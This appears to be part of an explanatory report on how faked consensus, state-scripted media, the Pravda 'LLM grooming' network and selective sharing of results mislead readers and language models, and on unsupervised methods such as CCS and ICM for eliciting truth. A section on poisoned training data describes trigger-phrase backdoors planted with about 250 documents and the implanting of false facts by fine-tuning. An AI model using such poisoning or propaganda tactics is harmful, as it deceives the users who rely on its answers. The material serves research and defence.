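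Ruwiki, a Russian alternative to Wikipedia launched in 2023, resembles such a site. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites*, it started from Wikipedia's content, and editors reportedly changed some articles to match the Kremlin's position.

### Three tactics

There are three main ways to fake the signals that a reader might use, and each defeats a different rule:

- *Faked agreement* makes one voice look like many. It defeats rules that count or weigh sources.
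- *Manufactured debate* makes a settled question look open. It defeats the rule that a question is unsettled if people are still arguing about it.
- *Token opposition* makes an untested claim look tested, because somebody stages a weak objection and then answers it. It defeats the rule that a model should discount claims nobody has argued against.

A reader who distrusts unanimous agreement because it might be staged is easier to fool with a manufactured debate, which takes only a few dissenters.

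Token opposition probably takes the least effort of the three. Suppose whoever wrote the book about the Great Pyramid and particle masses publishes a weak critique under another name and then refutes it. The critique would have failed whether or not the theory was true, so its failure is no evidence either way. But a model that treated it as competent criticism might raise the theory's probability from 50% to 69%. The trick is also hard to detect, because sincere critics write weak objections too.

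### Tobacco and climate change

The tobacco industry ran the best-known campaign to manufacture debate. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts it, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, then the world's highest-circulation magazine, ran an article linking cigarettes to cancer. The next year, doctors in New York showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours.

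In December 1953, the heads of six large American tobacco companies agreed to use science to counter the evidence that smoking was harmful. They set up a research committee and hired a prominent geneticist to run it. In 1954, the committee sent a pamphlet about the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The pamphlet emphasised studies that favoured the industry and questioned the rest, although the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

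The text of that period included statements by scientists and published studies on both sides. If a model trained on it treated contested questions as unsettled, it would have answered that nobody yet knew whether smoking caused cancer. The industry could get that result by keeping the argument going, even without winning it.

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes explain it. Climate scientists were not nearly so evenly divided, so a model that judged the state of the science by newspaper space would have been badly wrong.

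### Misleading people with real results

Weatherall and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that a propagandist can mislead people without inventing anything. In the model, scientists compare a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is in fact slightly better. They test the treatment they favour, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and learn from some of the scientists. The propagandist reads every scientist's results and shows policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

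Under many conditions, the scientists settle on the truth while the policymakers become nearly certain of the opposite. This happens even though every result the policymakers hear is real and no scientist is biased or careless.

A single round with 20 scientists illustrates how this works. Suppose the new treatment cures either 60% or 40% of patients, nobody knows which, and the truth is 60%. Each scientist tries it on ten patients. A cure is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is good as if it is bad, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is bad. A study with *k* cures therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment is good by

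1.5^(*k* − (10 − *k*)) = 1.5^(2*k* − 10)

If 120 of the 200 patients recover, the 20 studies together multiply the odds by 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. But small studies vary by chance, and typically about three of the 20 will have four cures or fewer. Suppose two have four cures and one has three. The propagandist passes on only these three, which together divide the odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26.

A policymaker who also hears from one scientist, with six cures, multiplies the odds by 1.5². Overall, the odds are still divided by 1.5⁶, or 11.4, so a policymaker who began with 40% confidence in the treatment now has less than 6%. A policymaker who heard from all 20 scientists would still be sure of the truth, even after counting the propagandist's three studies twice. In the simulations, too, policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive.

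Most methods for weighing sources would not help here, because the three studies are independent, their authors are reliable, and copy detection would find nothing. The policymakers wrongly treat a selection as a random sample. If they knew that the propagandist had searched 20 studies and found only three unfavourable ones, they should become *more* confident in the treatment, because a bad treatment would have produced about 13. But readers can draw that conclusion only if they know how many studies there were.

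The tactic works best on subjects with many small studies. If each study had 100 patients, the treatment would cure fewer than half of them in only about 1.7% of studies, so the propagandist would rarely have anything to share.

The tobacco companies also paid for research and published it only if it suited them. In the model, this is often less effective than selectively sharing other people's results. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists who try to be fair can have the same effect as a propagandist. If a journalist reports one study from each side, one with six cures and one with four, the two cancel out and the reader learns nothing, even though the full research favours the treatment by 11 million to one.

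### Agreement produced by governments

A government can produce agreement by giving many outlets the same text and punishing people who publish anything else. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for such text in a large open collection of training data. They found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions.

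Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The other 88% would look to a model like separate sources that happened to agree.

This text can change what models write. After further training on 6,400 scripted articles, a small model gave answers more favourable to China's government than before in almost 80% of cases. Waight and colleagues also had people compare commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, and they judged the Chinese answers more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models tended to favour a government more in its country's own language when that country had less media freedom. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

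These studies measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were false, and the comparison between countries shows only a correlation. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result alone could have other explanations. The training experiment is the most persuasive part because scripted articles had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates.

The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced 118 million state media articles in web data that developers use for training, and put their share of the Uyghur text at 17.8%.

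Censorship can also create the appearance of consensus by suppressing objections. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how developers prepared training data for a multilingual model, notes that Russian law suppresses criticism of official positions, for example on LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects is therefore one-sided even if Russians disagree in private. A model can't infer that a claim is true from a lack of objections when objecting is a crime.

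### The Pravda network

Russia also appears to produce text specifically for language models. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), a network of websites called Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network probably aimed mainly to influence AI systems rather than human readers, a tactic known as *LLM grooming*. Pulse Z reports that the network's output has since risen to as many as 23,000 articles a day.

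In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that popular chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises this figure because NewsGuard used obscure questions, did not publish all of them, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In the paper's test of four chatbots in April 2025, only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

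Nearly all of those citations came in reply to narrow questions that only Pravda sites had covered in detail. The paper therefore attributes them to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have written little, and finds little evidence of grooming. But both explanations can be true, because agreement is easiest to fake where no other sources disagree, and somebody has to publish the articles that fill a void. About a third of the answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports", which is the effect a faked controversy is meant to have.

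### Chatbot tests in 2026

The most reassuring result is in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test with NewsGuard that asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about false stories Russia, China and Iran had spread. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than the results below them.

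*GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine from the British think tank Demos, tested models on claims from a fake human rights organisation under EU and US sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) that 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims, 16.6% treated them as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed them, and 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a retired model that was never available in ChatGPT. Mistral objected that they had tested a raw model rather than its finished product.

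The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks disinformation online, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites had promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that both models repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers. For example, Mistral stated that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI it had not. When asked the same question eight times, Mistral gave answers that ranged from reporting no evidence for a claim to presenting it as settled fact.

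The 70% figure includes answers that named the source and expressed doubt, so it sounds worse than it is. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers to these questions), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

The tests' results are more consistent than their headlines. NewsGuard had published a fact-check of every story in the NPR test, whereas GDI chose subjects that lacked reliable coverage. Chatbots that search the web seem to reject false claims fairly well when someone has refuted them, and much less well otherwise. The tests therefore measure whether the web contains a refutation more than whether models can recognise a liar. Propagandists can exploit this by inventing events in obscure villages instead of lying about famous disputes.

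Citation counts are weaker evidence than any of these tests, because an answer may cite a source to refute it. For example, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of chatbot answers about the invasion of Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources, but this count alone doesn't show how many of those answers endorsed what they cited.

### Poisoned training data

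Chatbots that search the web can find new refutations, but a false claim can also enter a model through training, where it is harder to remove. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker may need few documents to poison a model. In their tests, 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, while 100 were not. The number was about the same for models with 600 million parameters and models with 13 billion, although the larger ones were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

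This doesn't mean that 250 web pages could convince a model that the Earth is flat. Hardly any other text contains the trigger phrase, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. The attacker has in effect created a data void, whereas a claim about the shape of the Earth has to compete with a great deal of other text. Further training on ordinary text also gradually weakened a similar attack that made a model switch languages.

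Changing what a model treats as true seems to take more documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by further training, which typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The Pravda network publishes more than that on a busy day. But the study trained its models directly on these documents, whereas a propagandist's articles would be scattered among billions of others, and developers might filter them out.

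A model can also keep the gist of a false story after losing its details. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on the false posts and asked them for accounts of the fires. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

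They often did so without giving the false number. The misleading wording produced the arson story even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24. A developer who checked only whether the model remembered the right number would miss the problem.

### Tracing claims to their origin

One defence against faked agreement is to count origins instead of sources. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes *provenance tracing*, in which software breaks documents into claims, follows each claim's citations back to the original evidence, and looks for sources that only cite each other. If the six invented websites all lead back to one press release, they count once, and the factor is 1.5 instead of 11.4.

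Unlike copy detection, tracing can use citations, dates and quotations as well as shared errors. But most of the scripted Chinese text appeared on sites that were neither government nor news sites, and a page that paraphrases a script without citing it contains little evidence of its origin. If a faker invents six separate eyewitnesses, tracing would correctly find six origins, all of them false. Tracing also would not help against selective sharing, because every shared result comes from a real experiment.

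Blocking known propaganda sites is a cruder use of provenance, and someone has to list them. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Sites on the list appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in one with it. But Claude agreed with the claim in 10 answers without the block and 13 with it, a difference too small to be meaningful. Other sites may have carried the same claims. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how material from banned outlets still circulates through the Pravda sites.

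### Signals that are expensive to fake

A model could also weight each signal by how hard it is to fake. Models still favour a sober newspaper style, which used to take trained writers but which AI can now produce with almost no effort. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations of them.

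Accurate predictions should be harder to fake, because nobody can copy the answers in advance. Forethought suggests scoring public figures on whether their predictions came true, whether their factual claims agree with primary sources, and whether they kept their promises. It also notes that people might game the scores by making only boring claims or deleting old ones that turned out to be wrong.

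When websites are cheap, a faker can create a perfect track record by setting up many sites and deleting those whose predictions fail. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future. If the faker sets up 1,024 sites and gives each a different set of answers, one is certain to be right every time. That site's record is evidence of reliability only if an archive shows how many sites the faker started with.

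Expensive signals also favour the rich. The tobacco companies could afford to hire a prominent geneticist and fund real laboratories, while an honest witness with a blog may have no expensive signal to offer.

### Agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write short notes that correct or add context to a post. Other users rate whether each note is helpful, and X shows a note only if it appeals to people who usually disagree, from across the political spectrum.

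The scoring algorithm, which X has published, explains each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, so nobody has to label users as left or right. When one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the last term accounts for the difference. X shows a note if its remaining "helpfulness" is high enough.

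Suppose 800 raters belong to one camp and 200 to the other. A partisan note appeals to 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller, so 74% of all raters like it. An accurate note appeals to 70% of each camp. The partisan note would win a simple vote, but the algorithm would rank the accurate one higher, because the partisan note's support averages 50% when both camps count equally.

This makes agreement harder to fake, but not impossible. If 200 fake accounts joined the smaller camp and praised the partisan note, its support in that camp would rise from 10% to 55%. The fake accounts would first have to rate other notes as the camp's real members do, or the algorithm would place them elsewhere.

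Manufactured debate is a harder problem. If one camp rejects every correction on a subject, no note passes, however strong the evidence. That outcome would have served the tobacco industry. And if both camps share a misconception, they may approve a note that is wrong.

A model could apply the same principle to ordinary text by giving more weight to claims that opposing sides both make. If Russian and Ukrainian officials both reported that Volnoye had fallen, their agreement would be hard to explain unless the claim were true. Claude used similar reasoning in one answer, noting that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitors. But governments at war hide their defeats, so a model that waited for both sides to agree would miss many true reports.

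## Why is truth hard to pick out without labels, and how few would help?

If two possible worlds would lead people to write the same text, no method that uses only the text can tell which world is real. The builders of the village bridge may have finished in 1874, the year given on the local history website, or they may have finished in 1847 and the website's author swapped two digits. The web page is the same either way, so a method that uses only the page will give the same answer in both worlds and be wrong in one.

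Choosing at random doesn't help. A method that answers "1874" with probability *q* and "1847" otherwise is right with probability *q* in the first world and 1 − *q* in the second, so its average accuracy across the two is one half. By Bayes' rule, reading the page leaves the odds between the two worlds unchanged. A reader can therefore rely only on what it already believed, such as how often local historians swap digits.

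Taken literally, this argument would rule out learning anything from text. The text we have could also come from a world where the Earth is flat and conspirators forged every eclipse table, pilot's log and satellite photograph. A reader can reasonably dismiss that world because it requires millions of forgeries that all fit together. The argument has force when two worlds that could produce the same text are both plausible from the start, as they are wherever well-informed people may share an error.

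For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was the main cause. A model trained on everything written by 1970 could have learned to pick out either what is true or what well-informed people say. The two coincide on most medical questions, and little in the text of the time would have marked ulcers as an exception. "What well-informed people say" also fits the text at least as well as "true" does, because text consists of what people say.

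### Measurements that contradict a theory

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines a chatbot of 1543 called LatGPT, which learned from vast amounts of church text. A user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes around the Sun. If LatGPT only repeated what it had learned, it would reject the idea because it contradicts the Pope. A better LatGPT would give observations more weight than the Pope and wait to see how well the theory predicts new ones.

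The example suggests a reply to the two-worlds argument. People who share a false theory may still record measurements that conflict with it. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted where the planets would appear and recorded where they did. A model given both could detect the errors even if every author believed the theory.

Astronomy also shows the limits of this reply. In 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon. Ptolemy's system can't produce them, because in it Venus never passes behind the Sun. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a stationary Earth, predicts the same phases and planetary positions as Copernicus's, so no number of these observations could decide between the two. Better evidence came in the 1720s, when James Bradley found a small yearly shift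 in the apparent positions of stars.

A model can therefore use text to tell two theories apart only if they predict different measurements and somebody has made and recorded those measurements. The model also has to treat the records as reliable. These conditions often hold in engineering and medicine, but rarely for facts like the date a village bridge was built.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

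A model may also have inferred more from its training text than it writes. If it represents the Earth as round but writes "flat" on a forum, researchers might be able to read the better answer from its internal activity. The two-worlds argument still applies, because that activity also depends only on the text the model has seen.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method for this called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true, and it has four steps:

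1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Is the Earth flat? Yes" and "Is the Earth flat? No".
2. Give both texts to the model and record its internal activity for each as a long list of numbers.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" lists from each "Yes" list, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.
4. Train a *probe*, a small formula that turns each list into a probability *p* that the text is true. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

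Training adjusts the weights to make the following penalty, or *loss*, as small as possible on average:

[*p*(x⁺) − (1 − *p*(x⁻))]² + min(*p*(x⁺), *p*(x⁻))²

Here x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ is the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving both texts 50%, so the second term penalises probabilities near 50%.

| *p*("Yes" text) | *p*("No" text) | First term | Second term | Loss |
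|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the reversed answer key problem applies here too. Burns and colleagues suggest that statements joined by "and" could solve it in principle, but they used labels for this in their own tests.

They tested the method on ten sets of questions with two possible answers. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Many of the questions, such as whether a film review is positive, had uncontroversial answers. The researchers also balanced the data so that each answer was right equally often, which requires labels.

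In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked it directly, but CCS still got 83.8%. The result fits the hope that a model can contain the right answer even when it writes a wrong one. However, correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the prompt may simply have been confusing. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models.

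### A million answer keys

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no feature of the questions can have the lowest possible CCS loss. The hope behind CCS was that few features other than truth would have a low loss.

A probe could get a perfect score by detecting only whether a question contains the letter k. If the question contains a k, the probe gives its "Yes" text a probability of 1 and its "No" text a probability of 0. If it doesn't, the probe does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

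A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. If we replace both probabilities for each question in any subset with one minus their values, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, the answers to those questions reverse, but a slightly corrected version of the loss stays the same. For twenty questions, the CCS loss alone allows 2²⁰ possible answer keys, or more than a million, whereas the encyclopedia and the flat-Earth forum left a reader with two.

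The theorems don't show which of these probes training will find. In practice, a probe can use only features it can compute as a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, and it tends to find the most prominent one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which feature that was.

In the first, they gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead predicted perfectly which of the two words the prompt contained.

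In the second, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the answer repeated the word attributed to Alice.

A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question at hand. The task was to name the topic of a text. In the prompt's opening examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes were still accurate on other topics and differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights. Without labels,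 a user would not know which kind of probe they had.

The consistency requirement also seems to contribute little. A simpler method called PCA does not use it and finds the direction in which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" lists vary most. Burns and colleagues found that PCA was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods tend to give the same answers.

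Stricter consistency tests might rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but they would not rule out Alice, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. A flat-Earth believer who says yes to "Is the Earth flat?" will also say no to "Is the Earth round?". A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a 70% chance that unsupervised methods based on consistency won't be directly helpful.

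### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* adds a stronger requirement, that labels should help to predict one another. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each claim in a set a label of "true" or "false" and scores the whole set:

*U* = α × *P* − *I*

To calculate *P*, the model estimates the probability of each claim's label from all the other labelled claims. *P* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. *I* is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true". The number α, initially 50, sets how much predictability matters compared with contradictions.

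Contradictions matter because calling every claim true would make the labels very easy to predict. With thousands of claims, there are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives eight claims random labels.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. It fixes any contradictions this creates, choosing whichever consistent labels score best.
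4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and does so more strictly as the search goes on.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on these labels. The table compares the results with those from fine-tuning on labels from people or answer keys, and with those from CCS.

| Task | ICM | Labels from outside | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
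| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The researchers at first thought these results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. They also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels for that stage. On average, this version scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

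The TruthfulQA result shows that a model can separate truth from popular error without labels for the task, but not that it can separate truth from what well-informed people say, because well-informed people wrote the answer key. The training data probably also included much of the text that corrects these misconceptions.

To see why this matters, imagine ten claims about the shape of the Earth and three ways of labelling them:

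| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | α × *P* |
|---|---|---|
| An astronomer's | 90% | −53 |
| A flat-Earth believer's | 90% | −53 |
| Random | 50% | −347 |

ICM would easily reject the random labels, but a model that has learned both doctrines could predict either of the other two sets equally well. In practice, ICM would probably favour the astronomer's set, because the prompt has the model label each claim "True" or "False", and the model has learned from pretraining how most writers use those words. This may also be why the method worked fairly well when all eight starting labels were wrong. But writers call a claim "true" when they believe it, so this doesn't help when they share an error.

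The researchers also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better, to match the taste of an imagined reader who loves poems about the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems favours the sun. ICM would also fail on a fact that nobody who wrote the training text had worked out and that the model had not inferred.

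### When something else stands out more than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models from 2024, under three conditions likely to arise in real use. One of the other methods was *bootstrapping*, which is similar to ICM but uses less compute. In bootstrapping, a model labels some examples, reads its own labels and then labels the examples again.

**Prominent features other than truth.** In one test, the methods chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense.

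This professor was right only half the time, although it is usually sensible to believe a professor about mathematics. The methods could not detect this without labels, but a few labelled problems would have revealed it.

A test with real political statements from PolitiFact is more relevant to judging sources. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, left-wing or right-wing, and the two were unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only methods that combined many PCA directions avoided this. A developer who used the other methods to find reliable newspapers might instead get a list of left-wing or right-wing ones.

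**Unbalanced data.** CCS should work best when half of the claims are true. If every claim is false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the mathematics solutions were correct. But when all were incorrect, they did at least as well as on balanced data, which surprised the researchers. These results make it hard to predict how the methods would do on a flat-Earth book in which most of the claims are false.

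**Questions without an answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in between.

They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. The figure would be 100% for a method that gave correct solutions a score of 1, incorrect ones −1 and all opinions 0, and 50% for a method that scored the opinions as confidently as the mathematics. Every method without labels for the task itself was below 60%, although some were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones.

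Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised* that bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal opinions as correct. Some other methods only learned to tell mathematics from politics. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use.

### How many labels would help?

If the truth is one of several consistent viewpoints inside a model, a few labels may be enough to pick it out. Suppose a search finds 1,024 candidates, one of which is the truth. If each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

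Questions chosen at random are less efficient. If a false candidate differs from the truth on a share *d* of questions, the chance that it matches *m* correct labels is (1 − *d*)^*m*. The last column of the table shows how many labels would leave at most a 1% chance that any of the 1,023 false candidates matches them all.

| Share of questions on which each false candidate is wrong | Chance that one of them survives 30 labels | Labels needed to remove all 1,023 |
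|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.002% | 33 |
| 5% | 21% | 225 |
| 1% | 74% | 1,148 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

A few dozen labels could therefore rule out a flat-Earth viewpoint, if enough of them are about the Earth. Ruling out a viewpoint that is wrong about only one question in a hundred requires more than a thousand labels. The last row applies to "what well-informed people say" when well-informed people supply the labels, because the labels then contain the same errors. For example, a panel of doctors in 1970 would have labelled "stress causes ulcers" as true, and adding more doctors would not have corrected the error.

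Labels on easy questions have a similar weakness. Canavan and colleagues trained probes using both the CCS loss on unlabelled problems and labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. They also combined 128 or 256 probes, giving more weight to those that did well on the easy task. These combinations sometimes helped, but none was reliable under all three conditions. This is unsurprising, since left-wing and right-wing writers agree about which number is larger. To separate truth from political leaning, the labels should cover both accurate and inaccurate statements from each side.

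The labelled examples usually need to include falsehoods as well as truths. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a detector trained only on correct statements typically can't learn to recognise incorrect ones, but that labelled examples of both make this possible in principle.

A number puzzle shows the difficulty. If you are told that 2, 4, 6 and 8 follow a rule, the rule could be "even numbers" or "all whole numbers", and seeing more even numbers will never rule out the second. Learning that 3 breaks the rule is enough to rule it out. The paper leaves open how many false examples a detector needs and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong.

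### Labelling part of the internet

One objection to Oleg Trott's partial labelling proposal in *Recursion in AI is scary. But let’s talk solutions* was that nobody could label enough text. Trott replied that the proposal needs only enough labels to teach a model the concept of right and wrong. Another objection was that the small pieces of text a model predicts have no truth value by themselves, so Trott suggested putting a marker before each paragraph or sentence instead. To get an answer, a user would start with the marker for "true", and the model would continue with text to match.

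Trott didn't test this. In an earlier experiment, fine-tuning the chatbot Alpaca on truthful answers made it more truthful about unrelated facts, so a model may be able to extend labels to unlabeled text. But models trained on invented stories about Ed Sheeran absorbed them as fact despite repeated warnings that they were false. A marker for "false" might also fail to stop a model from treating the text after it as true.

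Which paragraphs are labelled probably matters more than how many. If all the "true" paragraphs come from encyclopedias and all the "false" ones from conspiracy forums, the model can learn to recognise an encyclopedia's style instead of truth. The most useful labels would mark errors in encyclopedias and correct statements on forums. If 5% of the labelled paragraphs are of this kind, 100 labels provide only about five examples that separate truth from style, and a few labelling mistakes could obscure the difference.

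### Questions with an outside check

Outside checks don't depend on what people believe, so they can correct errors that everyone shares. But they are available only for some kinds of question.

| Question | Outside check | How soon it gives an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | A program that checks every step | Usually within minutes |
| Does this software do what it should? | Running it on test cases | Usually within minutes |
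| Will this candidate win the election? | The result | On a known date |
| Does this bacterium cause ulcers? | Experiments and clinical trials | Months or years |
| Was the bridge built in 1847 or 1874? | Tree rings, if it has original timbers | Weeks, if at all |
| What did two ministers agree in private? | Usually none | Perhaps never |
| Is there an afterlife? | None that anyone has agreed on | Unknown |

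A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. A false belief shared by every mathematician would not get past it. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on a case nobody tried.

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, even in politics, economics and other subjects where formal proof is impossible. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

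This score, where lower is better, rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% gives an expected score of 0.30, and saying 50% gives 0.25.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of between 0.20 and 0.27 for a range of models and 0.15 for a crowd of human forecasters. The worst models would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Training a model to improve its Brier score made its forecasts considerably better. It improved both at telling likely events from unlikely ones and at matching its stated confidence to how often it was right.

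The same study found little sign that such gains carry over to other subjects. There was no correlation between how much an instruction helped models with forecasting and how much it helped them review academic papers. Training models to be more consistent didn't make their forecasts more accurate either. The researchers call the study preliminary, but it's a reason not to assume that a model trained on questions with outside checks will also be right about philosophy or secret meetings.
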